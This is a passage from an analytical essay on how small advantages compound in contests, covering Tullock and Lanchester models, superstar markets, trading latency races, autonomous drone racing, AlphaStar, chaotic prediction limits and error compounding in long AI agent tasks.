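The number of rounds needed is inversely proportional to the square of the edge. A side with a 51% chance of winning each round has a fifth of the edge of a side with 55%, so it needs about 25 times as many rounds, roughly 2,500, to reach the same 84% chance of winning overall. A real but very small edge may never show in any contest that people have time to hold.

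All of this assumes the rounds are independent. A hundred battles under the same commander, or a hundred decisions by the same model with the same blind spot, may share one piece of good or bad luck, and repetition won't average it out.

Losses can also carry over from round to round. In the problem that mathematicians call gambler's ruin, each side starts with a stock of units, the loser of each round hands one unit to the winner, and play stops when one side has none left. If each side starts with n units and the better side wins each round with probability p, its chance of ruining the other is

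p^n/(p^n + (1 − p)^n).

This is Tullock's formula, where strength is the chance of winning a round and the decisiveness parameter is the starting stock. A side with a 52% chance of winning each round wins the contest 52% of the time if both sides start with one unit, 69% of the time if they start with 10, and about 98% of the time if they start with 50. *Clausewitz on Auctions* (Häfner, 2012) similarly models war as a tug-of-war between two teams, made up of separate battles. The side that makes the greater effort always wins the battle, but the outcome of the war as a whole follows Tullock's formula.

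A small edge in each round can outweigh a large disadvantage in resources. A side that starts with 10 units against an opponent's 90 wins the game 55% of the time if it has a 52% chance of winning each round, compared with 10% if the rounds are even. Its risk of losing the game is greatest early on, when a short run of losses would eliminate it.

The 98% result depends on two features of the game that real contests often lack. The first is that the loser of each round gives a unit to the winner. If the loser's unit is simply destroyed, the first side to lose 50 rounds is ruined, which makes the contest a best-of-99 series, and the better side's chance drops to about 66%. The second is the game's length, which averages about 1,200 rounds when each side starts with 50 units. A weaker side that can choose the stakes would instead bet all 50 units on one round, which raises its chance from about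 2% to 48%.

### Lanchester's laws

*Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson, 1990) recounts how, in 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for accumulating losses to show why an army should concentrate its forces. The square law assumes that every unit can see and aim at the enemy, moves to a new target immediately after each kill, and stays equally effective throughout.

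Let A and B be the numbers of units on each side. Each A unit destroys a enemy units per minute, and each B unit destroys b. Then

dB/dt = −aA and dA/dt = −bB.

Multiply the first equation by bB and the second by aA. Both right-hand sides become −abAB, so bB·dB/dt always equals aA·dA/dt, and the quantity

aA² − bB²

stays the same from the start of the fight to the end. If it is positive, A wins. Fighting strength is therefore effectiveness multiplied by the square of numbers.

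Suppose each side has 100 units and A's are 20% more effective, so a = 1.2 and b = 1. The constant, aA² − bB², is 1.2 × 10,000 − 10,000 = 2,000. When B has no units left, 1.2A² = 2,000, so A still has about 41. A's advantage grows during the fight because the units B loses early can't shoot back later.

But a side's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers, so B can cancel A's 20% advantage with only about 10% more units (1.095² is about 1.2). Poor organisation can also cancel the advantage. If A sends its 100 units in two groups of 50, one after the other, B's 100 units destroy both groups and about 63 of them survive.

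Lanchester's linear law applies when units fire into an area without aiming, or fight one against one. With unaimed fire, a side's losses depend on both the number of enemies shooting and the number of its own units that can be hit, so dB/dt = −aAB and dA/dt = −bAB. The constant is now aA − bB, so a side's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. In the table, each side starts with 100 units.

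| A's edge in effectiveness | Law | A's survivors when B has none | Extra units with which B cancels the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Square | 41 | 10% |
| 20% | Linear | 17 | 20% |
| 1% | Square | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1% | Linear | 1 | 1% |

Neither version of Lanchester's model includes chance. Hirshleifer notes that the side with the greater fighting strength is certain to win. Even an edge of a thousandth of a percent would be enough. This makes Lanchester's model the extreme case of Tullock's, with the exponent m set to infinity.

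Real battles don't follow these equations closely. *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), from the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, lists nine tests on historical data. None established the square law, and none really established the linear law. The institute developed the data for all nine tests, but other researchers ran eight of them without its knowledge. One of those eight, *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004), used daily records from two large Second World War battles to test the square law, the linear law and a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers. None fitted particularly well or beat the others consistently, and with suitable coefficients all three gave about the same result. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) had already rejected the square and linear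 laws for the Ardennes after adding air sorties and the days that an earlier analysis left out.

A comparison across centuries is stronger evidence against the square law in particular. Lanchester argued that numbers count for more in modern combat than in older forms because modern weapons let many units fire at the same target. If he was right, the relationship between the two sides' numbers and their losses should have changed. The Dupuy Institute compared battles from 1600 to 1900 with battles from 1904 to 1991 and found no significant change.

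The fit is poor partly because armies rarely fight until one side has nothing left. *Combat Models and Historical Data*, a study of American Civil War battles, found limited support for Lanchester-type equations and modelled the chance of winning using only the fraction of its force each side could lose and still go on fighting. Stopping early greatly reduces the effect of an edge. In the example with 100 units a side and a 20% advantage for A, B is down to 80 units when A is down to 84. If B withdraws then, A wins with barely more survivors than B. If A withdraws after losing 15% of its force and B only after losing 20%, B wins.

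Lucas and Turkes also found that no law with constant effectiveness fitted very well. The square law may still hold for an hour at a time between units that can all see one another, which is the situation Lanchester described, but daily totals for whole armies can't isolate such fighting. The equations show how an edge could compound under those conditions, but they are a poor basis for predicting that it will.

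### Winner-takes-all rewards

Markets can turn a small edge into a large difference in income. The economist Sherwin Rosen set out the theory in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). According to Adler's *Stardom and Talent* (2005), Rosen held that superstars are more talented than less successful artists, but that the differences in success are far greater than the differences in talent.

In Rosen's model, small differences in talent produce large differences in earnings mainly because customers don't regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent performance, and because a performer can serve a much larger audience at little extra cost. A singer who is slightly better than the rest can then sell recordings to nearly everyone and earn many times as much as they do.

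Software meets the second condition unusually well. Suppose two AI models complete 91% and 90% of a set of jobs, each completed job is worth $1,000, and running either model costs almost nothing. A customer expects to gain $910 per job from the better model and $900 from the other. If customers know this and care only about expected value and price, the better model's owner can charge nearly $10 more per job than its rival and still get all the work. Even if the rival cuts its price to zero, the owner earns almost $10 million over a million jobs, while the rival earns nothing.

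In the same example, the better model's owner takes every sale, but competition keeps its income below the value of the one-point difference, about 1% of what the jobs are worth. If the owner had computers for only 300,000 jobs, the other 700,000 would go to the weaker model.

Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, argues that a few firms can take a large share of a market's earnings even where Rosen's conditions don't hold, and that in such markets small differences in quality may not produce large differences in earnings. Adler departs further from Rosen, arguing that people enjoy an artist more when they know the work and can discuss it with others. Among equally talented artists, one who starts out slightly better known can therefore keep gaining fans and become a star. If so, a dominant market share is weak evidence that the leader's product is any better.

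### When an edge is amplified, damped or cancelled

An edge can grow when the winner uses what it wins to get stronger. Suppose two sides divide a prize according to Tullock's formula in each period, and each side's strength in the next period is proportional to the share it has just won. The ratio between their strengths is raised to the power m, the decisiveness parameter, every period. With m = 2, a ratio of 1.1 becomes 1.21, then 1.46, and after five periods about 21, which gives the leader 95% of the prize. With m = 1 the ratio stays at 1.1. With m = 0.5 it shrinks, and after five periods the sides are practically equal. Hirshleifer's 2000 paper reaches a similar conclusion from a fuller model, in which each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. In that model, one side probably ends up dominant in the long run unless the decisiveness parameter is relatively low.

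The argument that a short lead in AI could become permanent depends on this kind of feedback. A developer whose models speed up its own research has some feedback, but how much depends on whether a 10% better model gives more or less than a 10% advantage in building the next one. A single contest, however one-sided, can't show which is true.

A small edge matters less when stalemate is likely. Jia and colleagues describe a version of Tullock's formula that treats a draw as a win for a third contestant of fixed strength. With a 10% edge, m = 10, and a draw ten times as likely as a win for the weaker side, the stronger side still wins 2.6 times as often as its opponent. But it wins only 19% of contests, and 74% end in a draw. A deterrent or a strong defence can have this effect without making the weaker side any more likely to win.

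Leaders also ease off when they are safely ahead, and results that include such games understate what the stronger team could have done. When one of the surveyed studies fitted contest functions to professional basketball, its author removed every game in which a team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches in that position often rest their best players. He also removed games late in the season, when some teams had already secured first place and others had lost all hope. A contest's organiser may also weaken the edge on purpose. Jia and colleagues cite work showing that an organiser who wants the most total effort should favour the contestant with less at stake, since a lopsided contest gives both sides a reason to hold back.

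A rival can cancel an edge entirely by making up the difference elsewhere, as B does with 10% more units, or by copying it. Copying works best when few rounds have been played. If a side with a 55% chance of winning each round keeps that chance throughout a best-of-101 series, it wins the series about 84% of the time. If its opponent matches the upgrade after 20 rounds and the other 81 are even, the chance falls to about 58%.

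## How much is gained by seeing better or reacting faster?

An edge over a rival often comes from seeing more or acting sooner. Researchers have studied several contests in which one side clearly had better sensors or faster reactions. The benefit varied widely, depending mostly on whether the contest rewarded the size of a lead or only being ahead.

### Races measured in microseconds

Some of the fastest contests take place on stock exchanges. Suppose a trader has a standing offer to sell shares at £10.00 each, and news from another market makes them worth £10.01. Other traders rush to buy at the old price, while the seller rushes to cancel. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so a buyer whose order arrives first can take the whole offer, even if the next message is only a few millionths of a second behind.

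*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost each race. The researchers obtained every message between traders and the exchange for the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. There were about 2.2 billion messages, with arrival times accurate to a millionth of a second.

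An event counted as a race if at least two participants acted at the same time on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. Either all of them had to be trying to trade, or some had to be trying to trade and others to cancel orders. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail.

The last condition was the hardest to define, because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant. The researchers treated two messages as simultaneous if the second arrived too soon to be a response to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message, and the fastest traders needed at least another 29 microseconds to respond to the result. The researchers also capped the allowed gap at 500 microseconds.

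The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner beat the runner-up by 46 microseconds in the median race, and the most common margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived second but won because of small random delays inside the exchange. Races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

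Three firms won about 55% of the races, and six won 82%. The same firms also did most of the losing. The most successful firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in 18%, while the runner-up won 18% and lost 27%. So the leading firms had little advantage over one another but a large advantage over everyone else. The top six did about 80% of the trading at out-of-date prices, and 58% of the offers that traders took in races came from participants outside the six.

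The average race was worth only about £2. The estimated cost to investors was roughly 0.5 basis points, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. Races are so frequent that the total still comes to about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

The fastest firm wins each race in this market, but a larger lead doesn't increase the prize. A firm that is 10 microseconds ahead collects the same £2 as one that is 10 milliseconds ahead. Extra speed helps the leader only by protecting it against rivals who are also getting faster, which is why Aquilina and colleagues call the competition an arms race.

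The exchange could also remove most of the advantage by collecting orders for a tenth of a second and then matching them all at a single price, a system known as a frequent batch auction. A 10-microsecond lead would then matter only when news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, or about one time in 10,000.

### Drones against champion pilots

Drone racing tests perception and control as well as speed. Human pilots steer through a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions using only its onboard sensors and computer. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, or 15 of 25 overall. Its best time was half a second faster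 than the best human time.

Swift took 40 milliseconds to act on what it sensed, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. It also had a sensor that measured its acceleration, which pilots on the ground can't feel. But its camera took only 30 images a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120.

Faster reactions probably explain only part of Swift's lead. Swift took off about 120 milliseconds before the pilots on average, roughly a quarter of the half-second difference in best times. It also flew tighter turns and a shorter line around the course. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift planned further ahead than the pilots, who think at most one gate ahead. Faster reactions may have helped in the turns as well, so the benefits of reacting faster and planning further ahead are hard to separate.

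Swift reacted in less than a fifth of the time the human pilots took, but it won only 60% of its races against them. It was the slower drone in two of its ten defeats, and in the other eight it hit a gate or its opponent. Swift couldn't tell where its opponent was, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind, while the human pilots could slow down to protect a clear lead.

In June 2022, the same three pilots had flown time trials against a drone with much better information. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that motion-capture equipment in the arena gave this drone a nearly perfect estimate of its position and movement, and that the drone was faster than all three pilots. The difference from Swift's results can't all be credited to better sensing, because the track was different and a time trial has no opponent to hit.

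A single-camera drone from Delft University of Technology later won a knockout tournament against human pilots in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beating three of them in turn (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*). It completed the two-lap course in 16.59 seconds in its semi-final, and the fastest human time listed for the tournament was 19.14 seconds. However, none of the three pilots has a recorded finishing time for the heat they lost to the drone, and the drone has none for the final either. The result therefore depended on completing the course as well as on speed.

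Some of the Delft team's largest gains came from using the same sensors better. The drone's vision network could process only a small image, so the software predicted where the next gates would appear and cropped the picture around them. Cropping found 36% more gate corners than shrinking the whole picture did. Hard turns also overloaded the motion sensor, and two of four flights crashed as a result. The team then had the software replace the overloaded readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and the next three flights all succeeded. Seven flights are too few for a reliable success rate, but the fix shows how better processing can make up for a poor sensor.

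Human pilots could still beat autonomous racing drones in 2026. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reports that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat the drone of TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, in a best-of-nine final that January. They were tied at four wins each before the last run, according to the news site DroneDJ. The news agency Bernama reports that the drone hit a gate in that run and failed to recover. Bernama also credits TII Racing with the championship's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, so speed alone wasn't enough to win.

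The most one-sided result came from *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind. The team raced its drones against Schaepper, by then a five-time Swiss champion. Flying alone, he completed all ten of his time trials. His best time was 17.109 seconds, and the AI's was 16.065, about 6% faster. In five one-on-one races, the AI finished and won all five, while Schaepper completed only 53% of the distance on average.

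Geles and colleagues attribute many of Schaepper's crashes to the risks he took to catch up. If they are right, the AI drones' 6% edge in speed won partly by making him fly less safely. Sensing was also unequal, because the AI drones used motion capture and received the exact positions and speeds of their opponents, while Schaepper had only his video.

The same researchers also simulated 64,000 four-drone races. Drones trained to fly alone averaged 4.93 seconds a lap, compared with 4.96 for drones trained against a varied set of opponents. The solo-trained drones came first most often but failed to finish most of their races, usually because they hit another drone. Their 0.6% advantage in speed was therefore worth the risk of not finishing only if first place was all that counted.

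### AlphaStar's view of the map

In the strategy game StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's. A human sees one part of the map at a time and has to move a camera to see the rest. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a program that beat the professional players Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each without using a camera. The program received a list of its own units and the enemy units visible to them, wherever they were on the map. It still had to send scouts to find other enemy units. It therefore got the information a human could have found by moving the camera, without spending time or attention on the search.

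Oriol Vinyals, one of AlphaStar's developers, said the team let the system play without moving the camera mostly to save computation, since a game then took only about 1,000 moves.

DeepMind then trained two new versions for seven days, one with the original view and one that had to move a camera as human players do. The camera version was almost as strong on DeepMind's internal rating scale. It lost an exhibition game to MaNa, but that loss is weak evidence of the camera's effect, because the version that had beaten him 5–0 came from a 14-day training run. The internal comparison is better evidence because both versions had the same training time, although they were tested only against other AI players.

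DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won through better decisions, not faster reactions or its view of the map. Its average delay between seeing and acting was 350 milliseconds, and it made about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa.

Short bursts may not show up in an average, however, and DeepMind acknowledged that AlphaStar's rate of effective actions sometimes rose above both players'. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* argued that superhuman control of individual units undermines the claim that the program outthought its opponents. AI researcher Vanessa Volz said in the same article that some of its strategies were unfamiliar to the professionals, so it may have surprised them more than it outthought them.

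A later version of AlphaStar answered part of this criticism. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave it a camera view and limited its rate of action. It played anonymously on the game's official online service and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, so it didn't need the wider view or unlimited speed to play at a very high level. But it didn't play repeated matches against the same opponents, who might have learned its weaknesses.

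Vinyals and colleagues also retrained the program with different limits on how fast it could act. Much lower limits made it considerably weaker, but higher limits made it weaker too. The researchers suggest that the faster version may have spent its training perfecting the control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. Making a system faster can therefore change what it learns, sometimes for the worse.

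### How far ahead a better sensor can see

Better sensors can also help a system predict what will happen next, but in some systems the extra foresight is small. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting measurement grows exponentially. If the first measurement is wrong by ε, then after time t the prediction is wrong by about

ε·e^(λt).

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which small errors grow. If λ is 0.7 per second, the error doubles about every second.

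A prediction is useful until its error reaches the largest amount that the task can tolerate, written here as Δ. Setting ε·e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon,

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

A tenfold better sensor makes ε ten times smaller, which adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon. This gain is the same however good the sensor already was. In a system where errors double every second, each tenfold improvement adds about 3.3 seconds.

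AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses pinball to illustrate chaos. In a simplified version, a ball is aimed at the center of a round pin, but its path is off to one side by a small distance δ. It hits the pin at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way, so it bounces off at the wrong angle. If R is the radius of the pin plus the radius of the ball, the angle is off by about 2δ/R. After the ball travels a distance L to the next pin, it is off by about δ(1 + 2L/R). When L is twice R, one bounce multiplies the error by about five.

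If every bounce multiplies the error by five, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. Suppose a prediction is useful if it is within 2 centimetres.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces predicted to within 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.01 mm | 4.7 |
| 0.0000001 mm (about the width of an atom) | 11.9 |

A sensor ten million times more precise extends the prediction by only about ten bounces. The calculation assumes perfect knowledge of the pins and unlimited computing power. A more capable AI could come closer to this prediction limit, but it would need better measurements to get past it.

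Predicting one or two bounces further ahead can still decide a contest. Suppose two players bet on where the ball will be after the third bounce, and one measures its starting position to within 1 millimetre and the other to within 0.1 millimetres. By the third bounce, the first player's error has grown to 12.5 centimetres and the second's to 1.25, so only the second has a useful prediction. The extra precision wouldn't decide a bet on the first bounce, which both can predict well, or on the sixth, which neither can.

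The limit is also much weaker outside chaotic systems. If a vehicle moves in a straight line at a steady speed and an observer measures that speed slightly wrong, the error in its predicted position grows in proportion to time. Measuring the speed ten times more accurately lets the observer predict ten times as far ahead with the same accuracy. The atmosphere is chaotic, but nobody has a reliable value of λ for a war or a political crisis, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how far ahead an AI could foresee either one.

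### Correcting instead of predicting

Many contests don't require long predictions, because each side can look again and correct its course. Suppose a player could measure the pinball to within 1 millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error would reach only 5 millimetres before the next measurement, so the player could keep the ball on course indefinitely. A sensor with an error of 4 millimetres would be just good enough to do the same. A tenfold better sensor would allow less frequent corrections, but it wouldn't keep the ball on course any longer.

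Delay makes correction harder, because the error keeps growing until the correction takes effect. If τ is the time from one measurement until the correction based on the next one takes effect, the sensor's error must be no more than about

Δ·e^(−λτ).

In the pinball example, this is 4 millimetres when τ is one bounce and 0.8 millimetres when τ is two. Offsetting one extra bounce of delay therefore takes a sensor five times as precise. A system with a mediocre sensor and fast reactions can do as well as a slower one with a much more precise sensor.

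The Delft drone, for example, made frequent corrections, taking 90 images a second and updating its motor commands 500 times a second. Electrical interference spoiled many of the images, but Bahnam and colleagues report that the drone completed the full track even with half of them corrupted. It estimated its movement from its other sensor and corrected the estimate whenever a good image arrived. On another flight, 75% of the images were corrupted, and the gap between good ones grew too long for the drone to stay on course. It flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and crashed into the next.

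Correction also depends on acting in time. A real pinball player can control the ball only when it reaches the flippers. A commander may be able to redirect aircraft within minutes, but a government that chooses the wrong weapon to develop may not find out for years. The chaos argument is therefore much stronger against claims that AI could plan years ahead without feedback than against claims that it could outmanoeuvre an opponent from moment to moment.

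### When being first settles the contest

The value of acting first depends on how much a single action can do. Suppose two gunners take turns to fire, each shot has the same probability q of hitting, and the first hit wins. The gunner who fires first wins with probability 1/(2 − q). If one gunner sees the other early enough to fire k shots before the opponent can start, the probability of winning is

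1 − (1 − q)^k/(2 − q).

| Chance that a shot hits | One shot before the opponent | Three shots | Ten shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 62% | 82% |
| 50% | 67% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 91% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Firing first is worth little when shots rarely hit, because the gunner needs a long lead to be confident of winning. If nearly every shot hits, a lead of one shot gives most of the possible advantage. Thermal sights gave Coalition tank crews this kind of lead in the 1991 Gulf War, because they could often see and fire before Iraqi crews could see them.

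The trading races are an even more extreme case, since one message can take the whole prize. A race to exploit a software flaw before its owner repairs it can work the same way. In such contests, the first small lead is very valuable, but further improvement brings sharply diminishing returns. The leader is also easy to overtake, because a rival 10 microseconds behind needs only a slightly faster connection to start winning.

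A longer lead is more useful in contests where an advantage builds up gradually, as it does over the laps of a drone race. A faster drone can make a small mistake and stay in front if it is far enough ahead, and its opponent may have to take greater risks to catch up. But if flying faster causes more crashes, the drone can lose more time than the extra speed saves.

Better sensing helps most when it reveals something a side needs to know and couldn't otherwise find out in time. It helps less when the side can already see well enough to correct its mistakes, or is trying to predict a chaotic system far ahead. Restricting AlphaStar to a camera view made little difference because the program could still look wherever it needed to. A tank crew can gain more from better sights, because it can't find an enemy tank beyond the range of its current ones by looking again.

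## Why can a slightly more reliable model finish much longer tasks?

An upgrade can make a system err less often without changing its sensing or speed. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% is hard to notice on a single question, but on a task with hundreds of steps, where one mistake ruins the result, it can double the length of work a model can finish.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, its step accuracy. If p is the same at every step and nobody repairs mistakes, the model completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting p^t equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task it can complete at that rate:

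t = ln(s)/ln(p).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks make AI progress look slower than it is.

| Step accuracy | Steps completed with 50% success | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 99% | 90% | 61% |

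When errors are rare, the length of task a model can finish 50% of the time, measured in steps, is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Requiring 80% success cuts every length to about a third, but the ratio between two models' lengths stays the same. The difference between the top and bottom rows is one of degree on 10-step tasks and close to one of kind on 500-step tasks.

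The formula also shows how task lengths can grow exponentially while benchmark scores seem to stall. Each doubling of task length requires half the accuracy gain of the one before. A model that starts at 99% step accuracy needs 99.5% to double the length of the tasks it can finish, 99.75% to double it again and 99.875% to double it a third time.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks even when they know exactly what to do. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so it only had to execute.

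The researchers tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones that did equally well on the first step, as the compounding argument predicts. But at a constant step accuracy of 99%, Qwen3-32B would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%. Reaching 50% by turn 15 implies an average step accuracy of about 95.5%, so its step accuracy must have dropped during the task.

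In another test, models that reason before answering received all the words in a single turn. The researchers found the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula applies, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000. This difference of 0.04 percentage points in step accuracy is far too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect, but it produced a fivefold difference in length.

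### Errors that breed errors

A model can become less accurate over many turns because the record of past turns gets longer or because that record contains mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct record, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell further in both large and small models. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, which for a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

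Reasoning before answering removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. An upgrade that adds reasoning can therefore lengthen the tasks a model can finish by more than its accuracy on a single step would suggest. DeepSeek-V3 failed to add even four numbers in one turn, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100.

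Something similar happens in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software tools) and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures, respectively, resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because people can disagree about which step in such a task was the mistake.

Later experiments show that a single figure for step accuracy can miss differences between operations and changes over a run. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed 400 records in a row without reasoning first. At each step, the model had to number the record, add two numbers and flag any code that had appeared before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Errors in spotting repeated codes rose from about 0.2% a step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because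 repeats from 150 or more records back could only occur late in the run. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, while the arithmetic was little affected.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) set a harder test by having gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute MD5 digests, which are 32-character fingerprints of a text. Each calculation took 196 tool calls. The model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next, and a single wrong digit would spoil the result. With one provider, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. Another 71 sessions looped, stopped early or were aborted during development, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. By the formula, these rates correspond to step accuracies of about 99.75% and 99.2%.

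The Qwen3 models had done well without their earlier reasoning, but Pai and Xian's model usually failed within 24 steps when the harness dropped its reasoning between calls. Putting the same text in the model's visible replies did not help. The harness can therefore change a model's step accuracy by more than a new generation does.

The mistakes weren't all independent either. Seven long runs skipped from round 39 of the calculation to round 48, and all seven failed. A model that tends to make a mistake at a particular point may make it again when it retries.

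### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord used time instead, applying the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If h is its 50% time horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

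2^(−t/h),

so h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. A model with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 80% and 50% horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

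People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. About half of people succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would leave 6% succeeding at 12 hours, but METR's figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the average may mix people of different ability.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success is exp(−(t/λ)^k). The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the failure rate probably falls.

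The choice of curve greatly affects the estimated horizon at high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a k of 0.6 gives less than 40 seconds. Ord estimates that METR's logistic curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does, and METR found that the two curves predict held-out results about equally well.

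But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. Average success is then 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 45% success at one hour would mean only 20% at two hours. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within each task, because the longer tasks that the agent completes are almost all easy ones.

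Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a similar two-hour task. The task length at which it succeeds twice in a row half the time should then be half its ordinary horizon. In METR's data, Zhao's typical estimates for the leading models imply this length is shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4, which suggests the failure rate rises during a task.

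Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling failure rate. The evidence for a rising failure rate is weaker, because it disappears in the newer data when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing. It also depends on several assumptions that the data can't test. For example, tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an AI agent, and distinguishing this from a rising failure rate would require testing the same task at several lengths.

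In the Weibull model, halving the failure rate throughout a task multiplies the task length an agent can complete by 2^(1/k). With a constant failure rate (k = 1), the length doubles. With Hamilton's k of 0.6 it would roughly triple, and with Zhao's estimates it would grow by only 30% to 40%. The popular claim that halving the errors doubles the length is a reasonable middle guess, but nobody has established it for real work.

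### Repairing mistakes

The formula also assumes that every mistake ruins the task. If something catches and fixes a share r of mistakes before they do harm, the effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − r). A 99% model with half its mistakes fixed can go 138 steps, as far as a 99.5% model with none fixed. If 90% are fixed, it can go 693 steps. A lagging developer can therefore make up for a weaker model with better checking, unless the leader checks equally well.

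The hard part is finding the mistake. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into noticing that something is wrong, locating the first wrong step and correcting it. When Serval changed the record number in one of the model's earlier answers by 10, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. It recovered within two steps when a program supplied the correct number before each later record, but that program already had the answer.

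Asking a model to check itself is less dependable. When Sinha and colleagues had models recheck their running total every turn, the Gemma3 models did better at first, then ran out of room for text and did worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

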